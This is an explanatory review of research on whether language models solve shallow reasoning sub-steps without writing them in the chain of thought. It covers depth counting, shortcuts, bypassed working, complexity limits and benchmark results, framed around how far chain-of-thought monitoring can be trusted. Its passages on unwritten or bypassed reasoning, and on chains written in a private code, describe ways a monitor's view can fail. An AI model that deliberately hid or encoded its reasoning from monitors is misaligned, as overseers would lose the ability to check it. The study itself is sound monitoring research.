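# Sub-step depth in long reasoning tasks: whether language models solve shallow sub-steps without writing them out

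## What a sub-step is, how its depth is counted, and what counts as a shortcut

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question. Developers and safety researchers read this text, called the chain of thought, or have a second model read it, to learn how the first model reached its answer and whether it is misbehaving. How much they can learn depends on how much of the reasoning is in the text. A long problem consists of sub-steps, each with a result that later sub-steps use. Some sub-steps may be shallow enough for a model to solve without writing anything down, even if it could never solve the whole problem that way.

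### Why a written result differs from an unwritten one

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, called activations, from the layer below, combines information from different places in the text, and passes new activations up. One run from the bottom of the stack to the top is called a forward pass and produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text, and the next pass starts at the bottom again.

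In a later pass, each layer can also use activations from earlier tokens, but only those from lower layers. Layer 20, for example, can use what layers 1 to 19 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 30 computed. So if a model works out an intermediate result in layer 30 and does not write it, the early layers of the next pass cannot use it. If the model does write it, the result returns to the first layer as text, and every layer is available for the next operation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the chain of thought as working memory because it is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones.

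That is true of the ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* discusses exceptions, including looped transformers, which send activations through the same layers several times, and models that feed their activations back in as input without turning them into text.

### Counting depth

The calculation (((3 × 14 − 5) × 8) − 96) ÷ 4 has five operations, with the results 42, 37, 296, 200 and 50. Serial depth is the number of operations in the longest sequence where each operation after the first needs the result of the one before it. This problem has depth 5 because all five operations form such a sequence. You can't subtract the 5 before knowing 42, or multiply by 8 before knowing 37, and so on.

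Sub-step depth is the serial depth between one written result and the next written result that depends on it. It varies with what the model chooses to write:

| Results in the chain of thought | Depth of each sub-step | Results missing from the text |
|---|---|---|
| 42, 37, 296, 200, 50 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 37, 200, 50 | 2, 2, 1 | 42, 296 |
| 50 | 5 | 42, 37, 296, 200 |

If the model writes only 37, 200 and 50, it must get from the question to 37 without writing 42, and from 37 to 200 without writing 296. Those two intermediate values are represented, if at all, only in the activations. The problem has depth 5 whichever of these chains the model writes, but the most operations it must do without writing an intermediate result is one, two or five, depending on the chain. *Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes Explicit chains, which give every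 operation, Composed chains, which merge several operations into one step (as in "3 × 14 − 5 = 37"), and Implicit chains, which omit intermediate operations.

When a calculation branches, its depth is smaller than its number of operations. The expression 3 × 14 + 6 × 7 has three operations, but neither multiplication needs the other's result. A model can do both in the same layers and add the products in later ones, so the depth is two. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, treat problems of this kind as trees. One of their examples, 5 · (8 − (9 ÷ (2 − 1))), has four operations, each nested inside the next, so its depth is also four.

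In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) give a general method for counting depth. They draw a calculation as a graph in which every value is a node and arrows lead from the inputs of an operation to its result. The depth is the length of the longest path through the graph. The number of nodes divided by the depth is what they call average parallelism, a rough measure of how much work can be done at the same time. It is 3.5 for the branching sum (seven values, depth two) and 2.2 for the five-operation chain (eleven values, depth five).

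Experiments often use a cruder count. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), for instance, uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and counts a problem's calculator steps as its depth. By that count, the branching sum would have depth three.

The depth of a sub-step also depends on which operations count as basic, so a figure such as "depth two" means little unless those operations are specified. A pupil who multiplies 3 × 14 digit by digit computes 3 × 4 = 12, carries the 1, computes 3 × 1 = 3 and adds the carried 1. Dziri and colleagues build their multiplication graphs from such one-digit products, sums and carries, so 3 × 14 is deeper in their graphs than in the table above. A model that has memorised 3 × 14 = 42 only needs to look it up.

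*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a related measure for models instead of problems. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. The paper counts elementary operations on single numbers inside the network. One multiplication of the kind taught in school may take a great many of these operations, so opaque serial depth and sub-step depth are not in the same units.

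### Four things that go by the name of shortcut

Researchers use the word "shortcut" loosely. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, uses it both when a model guesses from surface patterns and when it solves a problem directly from the question while writing out the steps. A person reading the chain of thought should respond differently to these two cases.

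Suppose a model answers 37 without writing any intermediate steps. If it computed 42 in its activations and then subtracted 5, the 42 was a silent step. Omitting it matters little here, because the reader can recover it by doing the arithmetic. But if the missing result is a choice, such as which of two files to delete, the question alone doesn't determine it, and the reader may be unable to recover it.

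But the model could also have written 37 without computing 42. The last digit of 3 × 14 depends only on the 3 and the 4, so it is 2, and subtracting 5 leaves a number that ends in 7. The product is around 40, so the result is around 35, and the nearest number ending in 7 is 37. This is a heuristic shortcut because it reaches a result from surface patterns or memorised associations, without the intermediate values. It gives the right answer here, but with a rougher estimate of 30 for the product, it gives 27. Dziri and colleagues found that models from 2023 picked up similar patterns in multiplication, predicting the last digit of the answer from the last digits of the factors and the first digit from the first digits.

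A model can also take a shortcut by recalling a memorised answer instead of following a pattern. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), memorised answers explain much, though not all, of what models get right when they must combine two facts without writing out the steps. With either shortcut, the written 37 is less reliable than it looks, because the model didn't compute it and may get the answer wrong when the numbers change.

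A test can have many steps and still be open to guessing. The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an informal test that gave models long chains of arithmetic and allowed no written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed able to predict the result of some long, simple chains without doing all the steps. To make guessing harder, the post uses new versions built from swaps, and from addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. These can produce any output value, whereas whole-number division sends many inputs to the same small output, which makes the end of a long calculation easier to guess.

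A parallel shortcut is a correct algorithm that needs fewer rounds because it combines parts at the same time. While a model works out 3 × 14 = 42, it can also compute 8 ÷ 4 = 2 and 96 ÷ 4 = 24. The remaining steps are 42 − 5 = 37, then 37 × 2 = 74, then 74 − 24 = 50, for a total of four rounds instead of five. The saving grows with the length of the problem. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds instead of the seven needed to add them one after another.

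The reader can rely on an answer computed this way. But the model never computes 296 or 200 along the way, so a chain of thought that contains them describes steps the model did not take. A researcher who searches the activations for 296 and finds nothing might also wrongly conclude that the model guessed.

In a bypass, the model writes out every step, but its answer does not depend on them. Suppose an experimenter changes the written 37 to 38 and lets the model continue. If the model is working from its own text, it goes on to 304, 208 and 52. If it still ends at 50, it may have reached the answer another way, perhaps by calculating it silently from the question or recalling it. It might also have corrected the error, and a single swap cannot always distinguish a correction from a bypass. A bypass is the worst case for the reader because the working looks complete and correct but has no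 bearing on the answer, whereas an omission leaves a visible gap.

### The question, and what would settle it

A model that fails on the five-operation problem when it must answer at once has to write out some of its work, but not necessarily all of it. If it can manage two operations silently, writing 37, 200 and 50 is enough. A problem too deep to solve silently as a whole may still contain sub-steps shallow enough to solve silently. Korbak and colleagues make their claim about necessity at the level of the task. They argue that for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use the chain of thought as working memory, and they add that other relevant reasoning may not appear there. The question is how much of the reasoning goes unwritten, and whether the model calculates those steps or guesses their results.

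In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Qwen-32B, an open model, solved 92.9% of the GSM8K problems with seven or more calculator steps when it could write a chain of thought, but only 7.1% when it had to answer at once. Without writing anything, it solved 53.8% of the problems with two or three steps, almost the same as the 54.2% it solved of those with one step. A seven-step problem contains several two-step stretches, so the model might be able to solve some of those without writing them out.

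The comparison is between whole problems of different lengths, so it does not show that the model could also solve steps inside a long solution without writing them out. The surrounding text in a long solution might make this easier, or a habit of writing every step might make it rare. Accuracy alone also does not show that the correct answers came from calculation.

A model can need its chain of thought even when the chain doesn't contain what a reader is looking for. In one test in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), two small models answered multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. They sometimes gave the hinted answer only when they wrote a chain of thought, yet the monitorability score for those cases was still below one. The test is only an analogy for arithmetic sub-steps, but it separates whether a model needs a chain from what the chain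 contains.

In the example, good evidence for a silent step requires that 42 not appear in the text before 37. The model's activations must also encode 42, and changing that encoded value to 43 should change the written answer from 37 to 38. Testing with new numbers helps rule out memory. If 17 replaces 14, a model that calculates will write 46. These results must hold inside a long chain of thought, because solving 3 × 14 − 5 as a separate problem shows only that the model can do it.

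If accuracy on 37 collapsed whenever the model could not write 42 first, that would be evidence against silent steps. So would wrong answers with only the last digit right. A model that always writes 42 but doesn't need to is harder to classify. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so, and this model has only the propensity. It takes no silent steps in practice, but a change in training might be enough to make it start.

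Most of the evidence bears only indirectly on single sub-steps. Measurements of real tasks show how often shallow sub-steps occur. Theory sets limits on how much a model can compute between two written tokens. Other tests measure how well models solve standalone problems without writing out steps. For example, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used path-finding puzzles built to defeat simple heuristics, and GPT-5.4 still did better than chance at a depth of seven.

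Studies that look for values like 42 directly in a model's activations disagree. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that models perform multi-step reasoning internally, but *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that later operations in an arithmetic problem use no more depth than earlier ones. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studies the two-operation case g(f(x)) and calls it an open question whether models solve such tasks by composing the parts.

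Experiments that alter, truncate or delete written steps show which ones the model's answer depends on. Studies of what models write and omit come closest to examining silent steps in ordinary use, but the text doesn't show whether the model computed a missing intermediate result silently, guessed without it or never needed it.

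## How real tasks break down into sub-steps of unequal depth

The shallower a real problem's sub-steps are, the more of the working a model could leave unwritten. To measure their depth, a researcher has to divide a solution into steps, record which steps use which results, and count the steps that must be done in sequence. The counting is easy, but researchers divide solutions differently and so get different depths.

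### Turning a solution into a graph

Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025), in *DAG-Math*, treat each step as a conclusion plus a justification. In their graphs, the conclusions are the nodes and the justifications are the arrows. One of their examples asks for how many whole numbers k from −300 to 300 the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution. The main line of the solution has four steps:

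1. The equation gives (x − 1)² = k.
2. Solving for x gives x = 1 ± √k.
3. Only x = 1 + √k works, because the logarithm requires x to be greater than 1.
4. k must be positive, so it can take 300 values.

The conditions on x and k follow directly from the equation, so they add nodes to the graph without lengthening its longest path. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) counts the longest path because a conclusion may need several premises together, and a shorter path would skip some of them.

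These four steps differ in depth. To reach (x − 1)² = k, you first rewrite the left side as log (x − 1)² and then drop the logarithms from both sides. Zhang and colleagues mention only the second operation when they justify this step. Solving for x also takes two operations, a square root and an addition. The depth is therefore four if you count conclusions and at least six if you count algebraic operations.

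Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a solution can be divided into steps in more than one way. They get a unique graph for each task by allowing only one conclusion per step, but this rule doesn't limit how much reasoning a single step can cover. A solution that went straight from the original equation to x = 1 ± √k would also satisfy the rule.

Depth is also a property of a particular solution, and the same problem may have a shallower one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures the depth of logic proofs found by Vampire, an automated prover. It gives no depths for the task in which models write their own proofs, because the models' proofs could be simpler or more complicated than Vampire's.

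Models differ in how finely they divide their work. Zhang and colleagues graphed five models' solutions to the same problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and found that GPT-4.1's graphs averaged 17.8 nodes and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's averaged 33.0. Wrong attempts with many dead ends account for some of the difference. Among correct solutions, the averages still ranged from 15.9 to 30.2, although the models did not all solve the same problems.

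### Where one step ends and the next begins

Zhang and colleagues asked models to number their steps. Ordinary chains of thought aren't numbered, so researchers have to split them into steps afterwards. *TRACES* (2026) reviews the usual methods, which include splitting at every sentence or at delimiters, training or prompting the model to mark its own step boundaries, and having a second model split the text. It finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is.

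The units can vary greatly in size. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts the text after a roughly fixed number of tokens, so a boundary can fall in the middle of a calculation. *StepWiser* (2025) cuts by purpose and lets a whole integration by parts, which takes several operations, count as one chunk. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) points out that cutting at line breaks gives large steps for one model and small ones for another, because the layout of a model's text depends on the examples it was trained on.

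Two methods can still agree quite well about where to divide a text into steps. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a simple program cut the text at words like "therefore" and "however". For one small model's answers to science questions, its boundaries agreed with GPT-5 Mini's 91.5% of the time. This agreement doesn't measure how many operations lie between two boundaries, which may be one or five.

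People also disagree about what role a piece of text plays in a solution. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), annotators labelled the parts of a model's solutions to 31 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They agreed well enough that the paper calls the categories well defined, but one annotator sometimes labelled a sentence as reasoning where another labelled it as planning. One such sentence proposes using the midpoint formula to find a point's coordinates. It produces no result, so it is not a sub-step, but a program that splits the text at every sentence would count it as one.

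*Beyond Context Length* (2026) used a Gemini model and a GPT model to draw separate dependency graphs for each of 6,550 tasks that require reasoning over long texts. The two graphs had the same number of steps for only 46.7% of the tasks, but the same depth for 65.6%. For another 31.6%, the depths differed by one. Depth is the more stable measure, probably because splitting a step that isn't on the longest path changes the count but not the depth.

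An error of one in depth is tolerable for a task with a depth of six, but for a single sub-step it could mean mistaking one operation for two, and researchers need to tell these apart. Synthetic problems, such as the iGSM problems that *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses, avoid this difficulty because a program builds the dependency graph first and writes the problem from it.

### Datasets that annotate each step

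Some datasets do come with an answer for every step. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built 967 questions that each combine four simpler ones, called hops. Human reviewers checked every hop and its answer. One question asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* dates from a certain number of years before 1968, where the number of years is the number of three-member committees that seven candidates can form. The annotators give it four hops. The last column below is one possible count of the operations within each:

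| Hop | Answer | Operations in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Author of *Candida* | Bernard Shaw | 1 (recall) |
| Shaw's country of citizenship | Ireland | 1 (recall) |
| Three-member committees from seven candidates | 35 | 3 (7 × 6 = 42, 42 × 5 = 210, 210 ÷ 6 = 35) |
| Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 | Fine Gael | 2 (1968 − 35 = 1933, then recall) |

By this count, the longest path through the whole question has five operations: three to get 35, one for the subtraction, and one to recall the party. In the annotators' graph, the longest path has only three hops and runs through Shaw and Ireland.

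Gu and colleagues tested models on each hop separately, supplying the correct answers to the earlier hops. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.4 chose the right answer out of four 85.6%, 87.0% and 84.8% of the time on the first three hops, but only 66.1% of the time on the last. The last hop might be deeper, as it is in the *Candida* question, or it might need rarer facts. Nobody counted the operations in each hop, so we can't tell these explanations apart from the results.

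The annotations show that models often fail a full question even when they can solve its parts. When models answered all four hops correctly one at a time, they answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time without a chain of thought. Asking for a chain of thought added 21.9 percentage points. These figures are averages over many models, some of which wrote out reasoning even when told to give only the answer. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged 611 tokens, compared with 13 for GPT-5.4. The gap between solving the parts and solving the full question without written reasoning may therefore be larger than these figures suggest.

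Hop counts also vary in other collections of multi-hop questions. According to the comparison by Gu and colleagues, MuSiQue questions have two to four hops, with about 80% having two, and FanOutQA questions have five or six. Omanic is an exception, since all its questions have four.

*Sci-MMR* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools, on 235 tasks that require combining evidence from the figures and tables of scientific papers. Of these, 125 have a depth of three, 84 a depth of four, 25 a depth of five and one a depth of six. The paper required a depth of at least three, so the lack of shallower tasks doesn't reflect what scientists actually do. These are the depths of whole tasks, not of their sub-steps. One sub-step could be reading a value off a chart, and another could be comparing several results.

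In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues published 2,894 graphs of correct solutions to competition problems. People checked 50 of them and found 49 reliable. Harder problems have larger graphs with more branches, but the average node has about 1.3 arrows leading into it at every level of difficulty, so most steps use one or two earlier results. A step with few inputs can still be deep, because each operation in a long sequence may need only the result before it. The published statistics cover nodes, arrows and branching but not depth.

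*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) examines how many reasoning steps each problem requires, using real graph problems and mathematical proofs. For code, the available measure is how deeply the parts of a program are nested, which describes the finished program and not the reasoning needed to write it. None of these datasets measures the depth of individual steps in real tasks. The time a skilled person needs for a task, another common measure of its size, doesn't measure this either.

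### Accuracy by the depth of the whole problem

Without that measurement, the nearest substitute is to sort real problems by a rough estimate of their total depth and compare how well models solve them with and without a chain of thought. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, by Tughanbulut Kurtulush of Vistula University in Warsaw, does this with three open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

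Kurtulush used five standard benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, MMLU and ARC-Challenge contain multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, and HumanEval contains problems that require writing a short program. He took 800 questions from each except HumanEval, which has only 164. When a model had to answer at once, he limited its output to 32 tokens for most benchmarks, 64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval, because programs are longer. The limit was 2,048 tokens when the model could write a chain of thought.

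The chain raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the two mathematics benchmarks. Kurtulush had predicted in a public registration that a chain would not help on the knowledge questions and might hurt. The chain did not lower accuracy on those questions, and raised it by at most 4.6 points. On HumanEval, it raised accuracy by 23.2 points for Qwen-2.5-32B and 9.1 for Llama, but lowered it by 28.7 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

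He then sorted the problems by depth, using calculator steps for GSM8K, the number of equations for MATH and the nesting of the code for HumanEval. The results for MATH are the most useful because they cover a reasonable number of deep problems:

| Equations | Problems | Correct without a chain | Correct with a chain | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 558 tokens |
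| 2–3 | 336 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 586 tokens |
| 4–6 | 175 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 662 tokens |
| 7 or more | 52 | 15.4% | 82.7% | 839 tokens |

The accuracies are for Qwen-2.5-32B, while the lengths appear to be averages over all three models. Without a chain of thought, accuracy falls by two thirds from the shallowest problems to the deepest. With one, it stays between 82% and 89%, so the deeper problems are harder mainly when the model can't write anything down.

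Even on problems with one equation, the model did far better with a chain of thought. If one equation meant one operation, it should hardly have needed the chain. Many of these problems probably involve several operations that the equation count misses, although writing may also help a model interpret the question or recall a method. Either way, this result is not evidence that a model could solve every one-equation part of a longer solution without writing it out.

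The chain lengths don't show whether models write out every extra step in deeper problems or leave some out. Tokens per equation drop from 558 in the shallowest problems to 120 or fewer in the deepest, but this could happen without any skipping, because a chain also restates the question, explains the method and presents the answer, and those parts need not grow with depth. The deepest problems have at least six more equations than the shallowest, and their chains are 281 tokens longer. That leaves up to about 47 tokens for each extra equation, enough to write it out with a short explanation. The correlation between the number of equations and the length of the chain was only 0.22, which suggests that the number of tokens is a poor guide to the number of sub-steps.

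Kurtulush calls his depth labels heuristic, and they are crude. Counting equations or calculator steps overstates the depth of a problem that branches. Counting levels of nesting can understate depth, because ten lines of code that each use the previous line's result have a serial depth of ten but may have no nesting. The GSM8K results also include only 14 problems with seven or more steps, so the 7.1% of them that Qwen-2.5-32B solved without a chain of thought is a single problem.

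The HumanEval depth results also look unreliable because they appear to use faulty scores. Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy without a chain of thought averages about 16% across the depth groups, but it is 62.2% in the main results. According to an appendix, an earlier draft reported 15.9% because a scoring program rejected correct code.

Kurtulush also labeled each benchmark by the kind of computation it requires. To check his labels, he had another model, Gemma-2-27B, label 964 questions individually. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.293, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. He had aimed for at least 0.7. Most of the disagreement was over ARC-Challenge and HumanEval, where the labels matched less than 5% of the time, compared with 87% for MATH. The low agreement weakens the comparison between benchmarks much more than it weakens the MATH results above, which don't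 use these labels.

The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, particularly those in MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush tested this for GSM8K using versions with different names and numbers. Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy without a chain fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, so memorization may have helped a little, but the chain still improved accuracy. He did not run this test on MATH. The study has a single author and used small models from 2024, so the depth at which accuracy falls may be quite different for current models.

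### When splitting a task reduces error

Besides depth, the number of possible answers to a step can also be a reason to write its result down. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat each step as a choice among m possible answers. They argue that the chance of a wrong choice grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is the number of independent ways the inputs vary in the model's representation of them.

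The exponent comes from two effects. If the number of training examples is fixed, more possible answers mean fewer examples of each, so a new question tends to be farther from the nearest example with the same answer. Inputs with different answers also lie closer together, so the model must switch between answers over a shorter distance. Each effect contributes a factor of m^(1/d), for a product of m^(2/d).

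A chain of thought replaces one large choice with several small ones. The number of possible final answers is the product of the options at each step, but the errors of the steps only add up. Splitting therefore helps when the direct error is greater than the sum of the step errors. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from the paper, suppose there are 64 possible answers and d is 4, so that the error of a choice is proportional to the square root of its options:

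| How the model reaches one of 64 answers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| One choice among 64 | 8.0 |
| Two choices among 8 | 5.7 |
| Three choices among 4 | 6.0 |
| Six choices between 2 | 8.5 |
| A choice among 32, then a choice between 2 | 7.1 |

In this illustration, two equal steps give the lowest error, and six tiny steps give a higher error than not splitting the task. With only four possible answers, answering directly would give an error of 2.0, and splitting the task into two steps would give 2.8. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that, for a given number of final answers, the best number of options per step is e^(d/2), or about 7.4 here. Dividing the steps into a longer chain can reduce the error if they have more options than this, but increases it if they have fewer.

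This is one reason a good chain might leave out some intermediate results. If a step has few possible results, writing it separately adds another chance of error and gains little. Such a step can still be deep. Whether a long sum is odd or even has only two possible answers, but finding out may take many operations. The theory is about the chance of choosing wrongly, and it applies whether a model calculates the merged step or guesses it.

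The support for the theory comes mostly from small networks that Nadgir and colleagues trained on artificial tasks. They also varied the length of real models' solutions by changing the instructions. Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors on GSM8K and MATH problems when its solutions were of medium length. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern on AIME problems, except on the hardest group, where no best length was clear. Nadgir and colleagues say these results do not prove that a best length exists. They also assume that the model can already identify plausible next steps, which is more reasonable for mathematics than for open-ended writing.

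Their instructions also show that a solution's length is a poor guide to its sub-step depth. The model received five versions of the same worked examples, ranging from one with only the important steps to one with everything checked twice. In one example, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. The longest version is several times the length of the shortest, but all five include 24 for May and then 72 for the total. Each result takes one more operation, so the sub-step depth is one in every version.

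## Theory: how much a model can compute between two written tokens

How deep a sub-step a model can solve without writing it out depends on how much it can compute before it has to write something down. Part of this limit can be worked out using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Theorists treat the forward pass as a circuit and work out which problems a circuit of that shape can solve, however the model is trained.

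### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function of its inputs. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A transformer has the same number of layers for a prompt of 10,000 tokens as for a prompt of ten. The longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process, so the transformer's circuit gets wider but not deeper.

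*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a forward pass can compute no more than circuits in the class TC0. These circuits have a fixed depth, and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. They use AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A single gate can read any number of inputs, much as a transformer layer can draw on all the text so far.

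Majority gates make counting easy. A transformer can also count, by averaging over all positions in the text, if it stores its numbers precisely enough. The proof allows the number of bits per value to grow slowly with the length of the text. If that number is fixed, a forward pass is in a weaker class, AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates and can't compute whether a long row of bits has an odd number of ones.

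Fixed depth still allows a lot of computation. TC0 includes sorting, division and the multiplication of long numbers. A pupil needs more steps to multiply longer numbers, but circuits can multiply numbers of any length at the same depth by using more gates. This doesn't establish whether a language model learns to multiply this way.

Writing adds depth because each new token goes back in at the first layer. A model that writes 100 tokens runs 100 passes in sequence. But the extra passes only help with a serial calculation if the tokens carry its results forward. Suppose a model writes 37, then "Now for the next part", then 200. It runs a pass for every word in between, but if it would have written the same words whatever the numbers were, they give the next pass no information about the calculation. As He and colleagues explain, such filler makes the computation wider but not deeper.

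### Parallel shortcuts

Suppose eight instructions each rearrange five cups on a table, and you want to know the overall effect. You could combine the first two rearrangements, combine the result with the third, and so on. That takes seven multiplications (mathematicians call combining two permutations multiplying them), and each has to wait for the one before. You could also pair neighbours, just as you can when adding eight numbers:

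| Round | Multiplications done at the same time | Rearrangements left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6, 7 with 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 1–2 with 3–4, 5–6 with 7–8 | 2 |
| 3 | 1–4 with 5–8 | 1 |

The method still does seven multiplications, but in only three rounds. It works because it keeps the rearrangements in order and changes only how it groups them. With 1,024 rearrangements, it takes ten rounds instead of 1,023.

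Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this kind of saving for finite-state automata in general. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and changes state according to each symbol. The cups are an example, with one state for each of their 120 possible orders. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can reproduce any such automaton with far fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. For a large class, the solvable automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the input.

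Liu and colleagues trained transformers on many different automata and found that ordinary training produced these shortcuts. The learned shortcuts were brittle and could fail on inputs unlike those in training, but guiding the transformers towards step-by-step solutions reduced the problem. A trained network may therefore have something between a correct parallel algorithm and a heuristic, which works on familiar inputs and fails on others.

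How many operations a model can do without writing them out depends on how well the operations combine, so the number of layers is a poor guide.

### Where the shortcuts run out

Some tasks that look serial have very shallow solutions. One is parity, which is whether a row of bits has an odd number of 1s. You could go along the row and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1, which takes a hundred switches for a row with a hundred 1s. But the answer depends only on the number of 1s, and a TC0 circuit can count them all at once. A TC0 circuit can also find where a dial with 60 positions ends up after a series of turns, because only the total amount of turning matters, not the order of the turns.

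The order of the instructions matters with cups, but that alone doesn't make a task hard for a shallow circuit. If the rearrangements form a solvable group, a circuit can work out their product in a fixed number of stages. The group A5, which contains the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, is not solvable. Pairing neighbours still works in A5, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the sequence, so no fixed depth is enough for every length.

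Nobody has proved that a fixed-depth circuit for A5 is impossible. Complexity theorists generally assume that none exists, which is equivalent to the well-known conjecture that TC0 is smaller than the class NC1. The proof about A5 by He and colleagues depends on a slightly stronger version of this conjecture.

A sub-step in a chain of thought that takes a person many steps can therefore be shallow for a model. A model could in principle find the parity of 100 bits in one pass and write only "odd". It could also compute a short product in A5 in one pass, but not a long one.

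### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the highest accuracy that any shallow circuit, with a fixed depth and a limit on size, can reach on inputs of a given length. The size limit matters because a circuit without one could store the answer to every possible input of that length.

Parity has a ceiling of 100%. If the conjecture holds, the ceiling for long products in A5 is one in 60, the same as guessing. In S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, a shallow circuit can do a little better than guessing because it can work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. He and colleagues call a task serial if its ceiling stays below 100% as the inputs get longer.

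The proofs of all three theorems start from the observation that running a transformer a fixed number of times, feeding each output into the next run, is still a computation of fixed depth. The whole procedure is therefore also a shallow circuit, and the same limit applies to it.

Necessity is about what happens when you delete the chain. Suppose a model has finished writing its chain, and you replace it with filler or a copy of the question before the model answers. The replacement doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so the passes that produced the chain contribute nothing to the answer. The only computation left is the shallow computation that produces the replacement, plus one more pass to answer, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

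The depth of a chain depends on whether a shallow circuit could have written it. Such a circuit might imitate the model's chains with some error. An error of 0 means that it produces the same chains with the same probabilities, and 1 means that the two never produce the same chain. If the model answers from the imitated chains, its accuracy falls by at most this error. But the imitator and the answering pass together form a shallow circuit, so their accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for shallow circuits. The error is therefore at least the model's usual accuracy minus that ceiling. For a model that always gets long A5 products right, the error is at least 59/60, so the two distributions of chains barely overlap. He and colleagues conclude that the tokens of a successful chain must build on one another over more and more rounds as the input grows.

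Locality concerns the work left when the chain ends. The model gives its answer in one pass, so a shallow circuit must be able to compute that answer from the question and the finished chain. By then, the model has already done any serial work that a single pass can't do.

These theorems don't depend on the model's training or on whether its chain is readable. A chain in a private code would also satisfy them, as long as its tokens carried the intermediate results.

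### What small transformers do

He et al. tested the theory on small transformers, most with four layers, trained to multiply sequences of up to 128 elements of a group. When the models wrote the running product after every element, they solved A5 problems of every length. When the chain was instead filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models then trained with reinforcement learning, which here rewarded only correct final answers, went from 71–80% to the same level.

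Necessity predicts this collapse for A5, but it also happened on the 60-position dial, where a shallow circuit can get everything right. The collapse therefore shows that the models relied on their chains, but not that the task required one.

The models that learned to answer without a chain solved the dial perfectly on inputs of 128 elements but did no better than guessing on A5. On a solvable group with 60 elements, they got only a quarter of the answers right even though a perfect shallow circuit exists, so training does not always find a shortcut when there is one. A model would get the same score by using counting to narrow the answer down to four possibilities and then guessing.

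He and colleagues also measured how far into an A5 sequence a single pass could keep track of the running product. In training, these models saw the correct product at every position:

| Layers | Elements multiplied correctly in one pass | Elements per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 7.5 |
| 8 | about 110 | 14 |

If each layer did one multiplication, the eight-layer model would have stopped after about nine elements. Combining neighbouring pairs, with one round per layer, would let models with two, four and eight layers cover 4, 16 and 256 elements. The smaller models exceeded these figures, presumably because a layer can combine more than two elements at once, while the largest fell short. Each model's limit stayed roughly the same regardless of sequence length, as expected from a fixed depth.

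The results for full-sized language models are harder to interpret. He et al. put the A5 problem into words and tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. An object starts in one of 60 named orientations and goes through a series of rotations. The prompt lists what each rotation does to each orientation, so the model only has to look up one result after another. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. Without a chain, or with filler in its place, no model got more than 3% right for any number of rotations.

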